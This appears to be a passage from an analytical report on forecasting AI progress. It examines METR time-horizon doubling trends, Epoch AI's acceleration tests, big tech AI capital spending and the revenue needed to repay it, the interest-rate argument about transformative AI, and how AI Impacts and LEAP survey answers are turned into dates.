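Doubling times of seven months and four months are both reasonable readings of the same record. The two forecasts differ by less than a factor of two after eight months, but by more than a factor of ten after 32 months. By then the horizon is 74 hours (about two weeks of full-time work) on the slow trend and 800 hours (20 weeks) on the fast one. The ratio between the forecasts after m months is 2^(m/4 − m/7), which doubles about every nine months. The horizon reaches 800 hours in January 2029 on the fast trend and in January 2031 on the slow one.

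A mistake about the present level changes every forecast by the same factor, however far ahead the date. If the true horizon in May was twice METR's figure, every forecast in the table is too low by a factor of two. Such mistakes matter most at short range. Todd noticed that METR's results track an index that Anthropic calculates from its own tests, and used this to predict that Mythos would have an 80% horizon of around 6 hours. The result came within weeks and was about half that.

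It's too early to check the January 2027 column, but the trends can be compared with an estimate for autumn 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam converts ECI scores into 80% horizons by counting about five points as one doubling. The ratios he gives imply about nine hours for OpenAI's models. Starting from 3.1 hours in May, a four-month doubling gives 8.8 hours by November and a seven-month doubling gives 5.6, which favors the faster trend. But if the starting point is Naam's figure of 4 hours for the Mythos preview, the two trends give 11 and 7 hours, and nine is between them.

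METR published its newest results in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the slowdown that would make the seven-month trend the better guess has not yet appeared on tasks of this kind.

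### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Forecasts that use a doubling time of four months instead of seven assume that progress sped up and will stay fast. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: ECI, the METR 50% horizon, an index combining several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch used the logarithm of the METR horizon, so that a straight line means a constant doubling time.

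It fitted eight candidate curves to each measure:

- a single straight line;
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models;
- a line that can bend once;
- five curves that get steeper over time, from one that steepens very slowly to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch tested the curves on results it had held back. For the METR horizon, it fitted each curve to the data up to January 2024 and compared the predictions with the results of later models. It then added one more result, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the record. The main score was the average size of the error on results within six months of the cutoff. Epoch also checked whether removing any one result changed which curve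 was best, and prepared the data in four different ways.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the pair of separate lines predicted best across the measures. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch is cautious about the cause because, within the same few months, AI companies also began using more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts).

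The exception was WeirdML, on which a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which isn't what companies have been training for. The three measures on which progress accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so a company can easily train on them. Epoch concludes that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration.

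This is good evidence that a forecaster looking six months ahead should use a recent trend for coding and mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about three years ahead, because several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, and curves that agree for six months can later diverge enormously. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, 3.1 hours grows to about 13 hours after eight months, compared with 12 for a constant four-month doubling. After 32 months it grows to more than 120,000 hours, or about 60 years of full-time work, compared with 800 for the constant doubling, and after 40 months the formula gives infinity.

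A six-month test can't settle that disagreement, so the arguments are about how AI works. Todd reports a common argument for a steepening curve, that an AI with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks of several weeks should also be able to do tasks of several months. A commenter replied that being able to finish a multiweek task doesn't make junior software developers as good as senior developers at running a large project for years. METR's March 2025 paper found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, but it predates most of the recent acceleration.

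Knowing what caused the acceleration would also help. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded that AI development there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI itself. If so, progress could speed up further as the models improve. Todd raises another possibility for Mythos, an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training, which would bring future progress forward and couldn't continue at the same rate. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that explains much of Anthropic's acceleration by faster growth in spending and other inputs. Outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should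 they be?* (2026)

### Errors at the top of the range

The test is least precise for the newest models, which forecasters care about most. To estimate where a model's success rate falls off, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. The January expansion raised the number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded test as nearly saturated.

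METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours, as Timothy B. Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." That range spans almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress even if time horizons double every four months. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus is right that there was more room left at 80% success, so the 3.1-hour figure is a better starting point for a forecast.

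Harder tests also cost more. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA had cost about $100,000 to make. Timing people on long tasks makes the problem worse, since one person working full time on an 800-hour task would need about four and a half months, longer than the horizon takes to double on the fast trend.

Another weakness is the small number of people whom METR timed. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the sample "exceedingly small" and biased, and argues that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3,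 and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the task lengths by the same amount does not change the growth rate.

This answers much of Witkin's objection as it applies to the trend. But ErnestScribbler admits that if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, long tasks would look shorter than they are compared with easy ones, and the doubling time would be wrong. Only METR has the data to check this. For forecasts less than about a year ahead, a 2.3-fold error in the level matters more than whether the doubling time is four or seven months.

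Contamination can also distort trends. A model may have seen the test questions during training, which raises its score without any matching gain in ability. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of contamination across widely used tests. METR keeps its tasks private to reduce the risk.

### Work that the tests miss

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It has found similar growth rates in other fields, but from very different starting points, so a forecast of a 12-hour horizon in software could be correct while the horizon for some other kind of work is minutes.

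METR has therefore started to test judgment. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five hard tasks, including a contest in AI research on a fixed budget and an exercise in conceptual argument. In November it reported that people were better than the models at scoring philosophical arguments. It also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 had nonetheless improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

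Naam makes the strongest case that real work is different, using figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own employees' use of AI. The companies' models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. The horizons that Naam derives from ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

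Part of the gap comes from how the two sides measure time. The people METR times start each task without prior context, and by one estimate an expert who knows the field might work up to ten times as fast. That would explain at most a factor of ten, leaving a factor of three or four for the messiness of the work, such as unclear goals and results that are hard to check. METR's follow-up studies also suggest that messiness matters, since AI performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of automatically. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

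Forecasters could easily adjust for a constant gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would trail the test by 20 months if horizons double every four months, or by about three years if they double every seven. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Five months is a short record, but if the difference persists, forecasters will need a separate trend for real work, and they have far less data for it than METR has for its tests.

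## Investment and revenue forecasts

Spending and revenue are easier to measure than AI's ability to do real work, because listed companies publish both every quarter. Forecasters try to predict three quantities. Capital expenditure is what companies spend on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and the chips in them. Chip and power demand is the number of chips and the amount of electricity those data centers need. Revenue is what customers pay, either to a company such as Anthropic for its models or to a cloud provider for computing power rented over the internet.

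AI companies usually quote annualized revenue, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, the annualized figure at the end of a year is much higher than the revenue it collected that year. If annualized revenue climbs at a steady percentage rate from $50 billion in January to $100 billion in December, the company takes in about $72 billion that year.

### Spending plans for 2026 and 2027

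Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta tell investors in advance roughly how much capital expenditure to expect. Such statements are known as guidance. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked the four companies' guidance for 2026 as it changed during the year:

| Month of guidance | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $200 billion | $175–185 billion | $115–135 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | over $640 billion |
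| July | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $130–145 billion | $175 billion | $720–745 billion |
| October | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion | $170 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent $410 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). The October guidance therefore implies growth of 75% to 80% in one year.

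The companies' total guidance rose by $80 billion or more in nine months, even though they decide how much to order and so ought to predict it more accurately than outsiders. Part of the increase had little to do with anyone's view of AI. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports that Meta attributed one of its increases to rising component costs. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reports that Microsoft's October cut followed late deliveries of computing capacity it was buying from other companies.

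Analysts can forecast a company's annual spending accurately and still be far off for a single quarter. Amazon spent $77.3 billion from July to September, about $20 billion more than analysts expected, but kept its forecast for the year, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026).

For 2027, Amazon has said it will spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant rise. Some smaller spenders have given numbers. Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year, up from $55.7 billion. SpaceX plans to increase its spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* ("Tech giants lose $900 billion in value because of AI").

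Outside forecasters have published figures for the whole industry. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) ("Big Tech's AI race worth over $1 trillion in 2027") summarizes a forecast that the credit-rating agency Moody's published in November. Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026) gives figures from S&P Global's Visible Alpha, which collects analysts' estimates. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* draws on the market researcher TrendForce.

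| Forecaster | Whose spending | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | The four companies above, Oracle and CoreWeave | over $800 billion | over $1 trillion | about 25% |
| S&P Global | Technology infrastructure as a whole | $790 billion | $1.2 trillion | about 50% |
| TrendForce | Nine companies, four of them Chinese | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | 60% |

The $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion forecasts differ partly because TrendForce counts more companies, but the forecasters also disagree about growth. If the four big companies spend $730 billion in 2026, 25% growth would bring their spending to about $910 billion in 2027, and 60% growth would bring it to about $1.17 trillion. The difference is larger than Amazon's budget for 2026. Moody's gives only minimum figures, however, so it may expect growth above 25%.

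Spending forecasts are in dollars, so they are a weaker guide to the world's future computing power than they seem. If spending rises 60% while equipment prices rise 20%, companies get only a third more equipment. Rising prices are a concern. TrendForce expects sales of AI servers to approach $920 billion in 2027, which EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes to higher component costs as well as larger shipments. Moody's found that customers had already reserved almost all the AI memory chips that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028.

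The power supply is slower to expand. The International Energy Agency forecast in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centers' electricity use would grow from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030, or just under 3% of world consumption. Connecting a new data center to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European cities, according to Moody's. Data centers could therefore use less power than forecast because it isn't available, even if customers want all the computing.

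### What the spending has to earn

Suppose that a company spends $500 billion on equipment that lasts five years, and that half of its revenue is left after running costs such as electricity and staff. It has to recover $100 billion a year, so it needs revenue of $200 billion a year. In general, if C is the cost of the equipment, L its life in years and m the share of revenue left after running costs, the revenue needed each year is

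R = C / (L × m)

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| No change | $200 billion |
| The equipment lasts three years | $333 billion |
| Only 30% of revenue is left after running costs | $333 billion |
| Investors want a 10% annual return as well as their money back | $264 billion |

Under the original assumptions, the $730 billion that the four companies plan to spend in 2026 requires about $290 billion of revenue in each of the next five years. If they spend the same amount every year, the requirements from five years of spending will eventually overlap, for a total of about $1.5 trillion of revenue a year. These figures overstate the requirement because some of the money goes to things other than AI, and buildings last much longer than five years.

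Even $1.5 trillion is only a little over 1% of the world's output, and an industry could earn that without transforming society. For example, sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $184 billion. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects growth of about 40% in each of the next two years, which would bring AWS to about $360 billion a year by late 2028. By the arithmetic above, the extra $177 billion would pay for about $440 billion of equipment, or two years of Amazon's capital expenditure at the 2026 rate.

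Jassy also expects AWS to reach over $1 trillion in annual sales within five to ten years. That would take growth of 40% a year for five years or 18% a year for ten. Neither growth rate requires AI that can do most jobs. In Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026), Jassy defends the spending by pointing to strong demand for cloud capacity and "a clear line of sight to attractive financial returns".

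The investment can also fail if transformative AI does arrive. Equipment that is bought in 2026 and lasts five years will be worn out by 2031, but Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. Suppose a company's $500 billion of equipment brings in $100 billion of revenue a year, and half of that goes to other costs. The company will have recovered only $250 billion by 2031. If transformative AI arrives seven years later, it will run on newer chips bought by other companies.

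The profits may also go to other companies. If several firms offer equally good AI, competition pushes prices down toward costs, and customers keep most of the benefit. Suppliers of scarce parts such as memory chips can take another share. A company's AI can also take sales from its older products. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled, but growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 17% to 12%, and some investors feared that AI was replacing the search engine. Chittum reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, erasing about $500 billion of market value.

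### How revenue forecasts have done

Most forecasts of AI revenue have been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several with actual revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached about $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, intended as an aggressive scenario, projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion at the time.

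Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. If it covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, their revenue would have to more than double in the five months after July. Todd says the result will probably still fall within his forecast range.

The misses are informative because the forecasters had done well on other questions and because *AI 2027* missed in the same direction. But there are few of them, and they all come from a single boom, so the errors aren't independent. In a year when customers cut back, forecasters might have overestimated revenue instead.

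Forecasts one quarter ahead are much more accurate for established businesses. Analysts expected AWS to take in $45.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, within 1% of the actual figure. They did worse on Google's search business, which they expected to grow 15%. Cloud providers can also base their forecasts on signed contracts. Alphabet had over $460 billion in contracted work in April, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026), and Oracle has reported $664 billion. Contracts are better evidence than a trend line, but they are only as reliable as the customer. Oracle is building data centers for OpenAI, so its forecast depends partly on whether OpenAI's revenue grows as fast as OpenAI expects.

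These links between companies also make it easy to count the same money twice. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 of that for computing, the two companies report $160 in revenue between them, but only the $100 that came from outside the industry counts in the payback calculation.

A forecaster can greatly underestimate AI revenue and still forecast the overall economy accurately, because annualized revenue of $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of US GDP.

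### Spending as an implicit forecast

Some people see capital expenditure as a forecast of transformative AI, because the companies building AI have the best view of its progress and are risking their own money. Sarma and colleagues call this the "market weight signal". No earlier AI boom came close in scale. The most ambitious project of the 1980s boom was Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge for computers, which received about $500 million over a decade. At 2026 rates, the four big companies spend that much about every six hours.

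The argument has three steps:

1. The companies know more about AI's prospects than outsiders do, and they lose money if they are wrong.
2. They would spend this much only if they expected enormous revenue.
3. Only transformative AI could bring in that much revenue.

The payback example undermines the third step, since ordinary growth in cloud computing could cover a large part of the cost. Sarma and colleagues object to the rest of the argument partly because it is circular. The companies that invest most also tend to make the boldest claims about when AGI will arrive. If a chief executive expects AGI early, the announcement and the budget both follow from that belief, so treating them as separate evidence counts one opinion twice. The spending also speeds up AI progress, so it helps bring about the outcome it is supposed to be evidence for.

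Even a small chance of falling behind can justify a huge AI budget. The managers of a $3 trillion company might see a 10% chance that a rival's AI will halve the company's value, and think that spending another $100 billion would remove the danger. The expected loss is 10% of $1.5 trillion, or $150 billion, so the spending is worthwhile. An outsider who sees only the $100 billion can't tell whether the managers thought the danger was 10% or 90% likely.

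Meta's behavior fits this explanation fairly well. In April 2026 it raised its budget for the year to as much as $145 billion, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that Meta didn't have "a very precise plan" for developing each AI product. Lee Sustar, a Forrester analyst quoted in Business Standard, thought companies kept making such bets because the potential payoff of leading in AI seemed so high.

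Sarma and colleagues also point out that a few very large companies have a lot of cash and few comparably attractive uses for it, so heavy spending may partly reflect the structure of the market. This objection is weaker now than when they were writing in early 2026, because some of these companies are raising money to build data centers, not just spending spare cash. In their most recent quarter, the four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its spending from its own operations. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, Finance.ua reports.

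The expansion relies on outside money, and outside opinions of it are mixed. Lenders have been willing to finance much of it. But in Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to increase capital expenditure. Moody's warned that if cash from operations keeps growing more slowly than investment, higher borrowing costs could eventually slow the spending.

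Capital expenditure is decent evidence that companies expect large AI revenue within the life of the equipment, which lasts until about 2031 for chips bought in 2026. It is weak evidence about transformative AI, and almost no evidence about whether such AI will arrive in 2035 or 2060.

### The argument from interest rates

Bond prices seem to point the other way. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024) that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high. A real interest rate is the rate after subtracting inflation. Their argument starts from a standard formula in economics:

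r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate and ρ is impatience, or how much people prefer having things now rather than later. The growth rate g is how fast people expect their consumption to rise. Risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, and would rather borrow and spend some of that future money now. Interest rates have to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. If impatience is 1%, risk aversion is 1 and expected growth is 2%, the real interest rate is 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%. If everyone expects growth of 20%, the rate is 21%.

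Expecting a catastrophe would have a similar effect, because people who think AI will kill them within a few years also have little reason to save. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether AI turns out well. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the same reasoning and concludes that investors thought transformative AGI by 2043 was unlikely. It adds that stock prices should respond too, falling for companies that AGI could replace and rising for companies that own AGI or supply what it needs. The stock price test is harder to interpret, because shares in chip companies would also rise if AI were merely a very profitable product.

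In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid a real rate of about 2.5%, which is typical of an economy growing at a normal pace. Taken at face value, this means that investors don't expect explosive economic growth in the next few decades.

The difficulty is that investors may think transformative AI possible without being sure of it. Suppose that growth will either stay at 2% for 30 years or jump to 20% after the first ten, with impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 1 as before. The rate on a 30-year bond depends on the probability of the jump:

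| Chance that growth jumps to 20% after ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

A 20% chance of the largest jump in economic growth in history raises the interest rate by only 0.7 percentage points. A bond's repayment is worth more to its owner if growth stays ordinary than if the jump makes the owner rich, so the bond's price depends mainly on the ordinary case. Putting the average growth rate of 4.4% into the simple formula gives an interest rate of 5.4%, which is too high because the formula ignores uncertainty. A 20% chance of extinction has nearly the same effect as a 20% chance of the jump, because in both cases the repayment is worth almost nothing to the lender.

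Government borrowing and central bank policy can easily move long-term rates by 0.7 points, and nobody knows investors' impatience or risk aversion that precisely. Even with no chance of a jump, the example gives a rate half a point above the actual one. Interest rates therefore don't show whether investors see a 20% chance of transformative AI or none. They are better evidence that investors don't hold a view like Ord's, which gives even odds by 2038 and would put the rate at around 5%.

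Investors could also be wrong, or might never have thought seriously about the question. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anyone confident of early transformative AI can then profit from the mistake, for example by borrowing at today's low rates. This is difficult in practice, because a trader who bets against 30-year bonds in 2026 may have to wait a decade to be proved right and could run out of money first. Those who expect extinction have even less reason to make the bet, because they don't expect to live to spend the profits.

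The formula also assumes that everyone gets richer together. If the gains go mostly to the owners of AI companies, workers who fear losing their wages may save more, which would push interest rates down. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models unequal gains differently and finds instead that interest rates rise well before the technology exists. In its model, households compete for wealth beforehand because their wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labor they control.

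Interest rates could also rise because companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers compete with other borrowers for the same savings. A rise in long-term rates during a building boom would therefore be hard to interpret as a forecast.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines how bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument predicts that long-term yields should rise if investors come to expect transformative AI sooner. Yields instead fell on average after the releases and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors became less optimistic about growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. The result rests on a small number of releases, and plenty of other news moves bond yields over several weeks.

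## Expert surveys and forecaster panels on long-range dates

Surveys can ask people directly when they expect advanced AI to arrive, while bond prices are only indirect evidence of what investors expect. Newspapers usually report a survey's result as a single year, such as 2047, but some of the choices made in combining thousands of answers move that year by decades.

### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

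AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents forecast milestones such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of them, chosen at random, estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half estimate the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

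AI Impacts then fits a curve to each person's three points to get a probability for every future year. It averages these probabilities across people for each year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. The curves are necessary because half the respondents gave probabilities for set dates, such as 20 years from now, while the other half gave years for set probabilities, such as 50%, and these answers can't be averaged directly.

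Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 answers to see how much each step of the analysis matters. AI Impacts had fitted gamma distributions, which are curves that begin at the present and can have a long tail. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can match two points but usually not three. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Adamczewski then used more flexible curves that match all three points, but the combined result barely changed, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

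The choice of average matters far more. Suppose that five researchers give these chances that machines will be able to do every job:

| | Five researchers' answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2060 | 0%, 2%, 5%, 70%, 95% | 34% | 5% |
| By 2120 | 5%, 40%, 90%, 100%, 100% | 67% | 90% |

The mean probability is higher than the median for the early date and lower for the late one, a pattern Adamczewski found for every milestone he compared. For FAOL, the point at which machines could do every occupation, many respondents gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 and many others near 100%, so the mean falls in the middle, where there are few answers.

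| 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL answers pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2843 date is so late because a minority of respondents give full automation of labor (FAOL) little chance even centuries from now. As long as a fifth of respondents are near zero, the mean can't rise much above 80%, however certain everyone else is. The 2110 date in the same row is from Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, and the published date is 2116. Adamczewski prefers the median but rates his confidence in that choice as "very low".

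Some statisticians recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very confident answers. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, it gives about 1%, while the ordinary mean gives about 5%. The geometric mean doesn't work on these data because many respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100% for any given year, and a single zero makes the whole average zero.

An average doesn't show how much the respondents disagree. Earlier graphs of the results included a 95% band around the curve. The band shows the uncertainty in the average, which is small with thousands of respondents, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski calculates that the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. He prefers to report two dates instead of one, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

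### Asking for a year and asking for a probability

People give later dates when AI Impacts asks for a probability than when it asks for a year. These are the median answers about HLMI in 2023:

| Asked for a year | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|
| 10% chance within 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
| 50% chance within 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| 90% chance within 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

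The typical researcher expected even odds by 2043 or by 2063, depending on the wording of the question. The published date of 2047 combines answers to both wordings. AI Impacts assigned the wording at random, so the two groups can't have differed much in their prior beliefs.

Answers about single occupations also depend on how the question is asked. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among respondents asked instead for the year when that chance would reach 50%, 85% named 2043 or earlier.

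Nobody has shown why this happens. One possible reason is that asking for the year of a 90% chance assumes that the chance will get that high. Respondents who doubt this can write 0% when asked about the next 40 years, but they have to invent a very distant year when asked for a date. Some did, and the mean answer for the year of a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years from now. This is also why AI Impacts averages probabilities and not years.

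The way a question is asked can have a much larger effect on estimates for unlikely events. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Questions about dates are less sensitive, but a 20-year difference is still larger than any change in the HLMI date between consecutive AI Impacts surveys.

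### HLMI dates from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts conducted its most recent survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The questions have stayed almost identical since 2016, so the four dates can be compared:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
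| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, then by twelve between 2022 and 2023. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also changed whom it invited. Through 2022 it wrote to authors at two conferences, and in 2023 it expanded to six publication venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the larger pool gave similar answers about extinction, which is some reassurance but doesn't show whether the change affected the dates.

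The FAOL dates have moved even more. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report a date of 2164 from the 2022 survey and 2116 from the 2023 survey, and the 2024 date was 2098. Researchers still expect the automation of every occupation to come long after the automation of every task, though the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates has shrunk from 105 years to 69 and then to 56.

In 2023, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and full automation of labor (FAOL) a 2% chance. Taken literally, these forecasts make little sense together. An occupation consists of tasks, or is itself a complicated task, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues accept that HLMI seems to imply that FAOL has arrived or is close.

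The misreading of FAOL as a question about adoption may explain part of the gap. A difference in instructions may also contribute. AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption when they answer the HLMI question, but not the FAOL question. That assumption should make HLMI forecasts somewhat earlier, but hardly by half a century.

The other difference seems more important. Before they answer about FAOL, respondents forecast when machines will be able to do particular jobs, such as a surgeon's. Picturing a machine performing an operation brings up concrete difficulties that the phrase "every task" may not. If so, the FAOL answers are more considered, though the examples could equally make people dwell on the hardest jobs. Respondents might also reasonably think that a job involves more than its tasks, such as knowing which task to do next. Portfolio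 reports that AI Impacts was still unsure after the 2024 survey why the gap is so large.

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools them, which gives a median of 2073. He argues that readers who can choose between 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL will choose whichever fits their existing opinion, and that most writers choose the earlier date. Of the 20 academic works he checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for either milestone. Six of these, including Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's paper on interest rates, gave only the HLMI date, and the other gave both.

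Pooling also has a drawback, because a date halfway between two incompatible answers may not match anyone's opinion. The safest reading of the surveys is probably that researchers' beliefs about distant dates are too unsettled to pin down to within a few decades, but that the dates they give have moved earlier under both question wordings.

### LEAP's AGI question

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its LEAP panel to avoid some of these problems. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so its dates could change because different people answered. For LEAP, the institute has surveyed the same people every month since June 2025 and plans to continue until 2028. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most questions concern events that can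 be checked within a few years, so the institute will eventually learn whose forecasts were good.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the spread in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A larger panel would therefore measure the experts' views more precisely but would not narrow the forecasts much.

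In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert thought it 80% likely that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's headline is the median only for futures in which that happens. The overall chance by any year is

P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, if before 2100)

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
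|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
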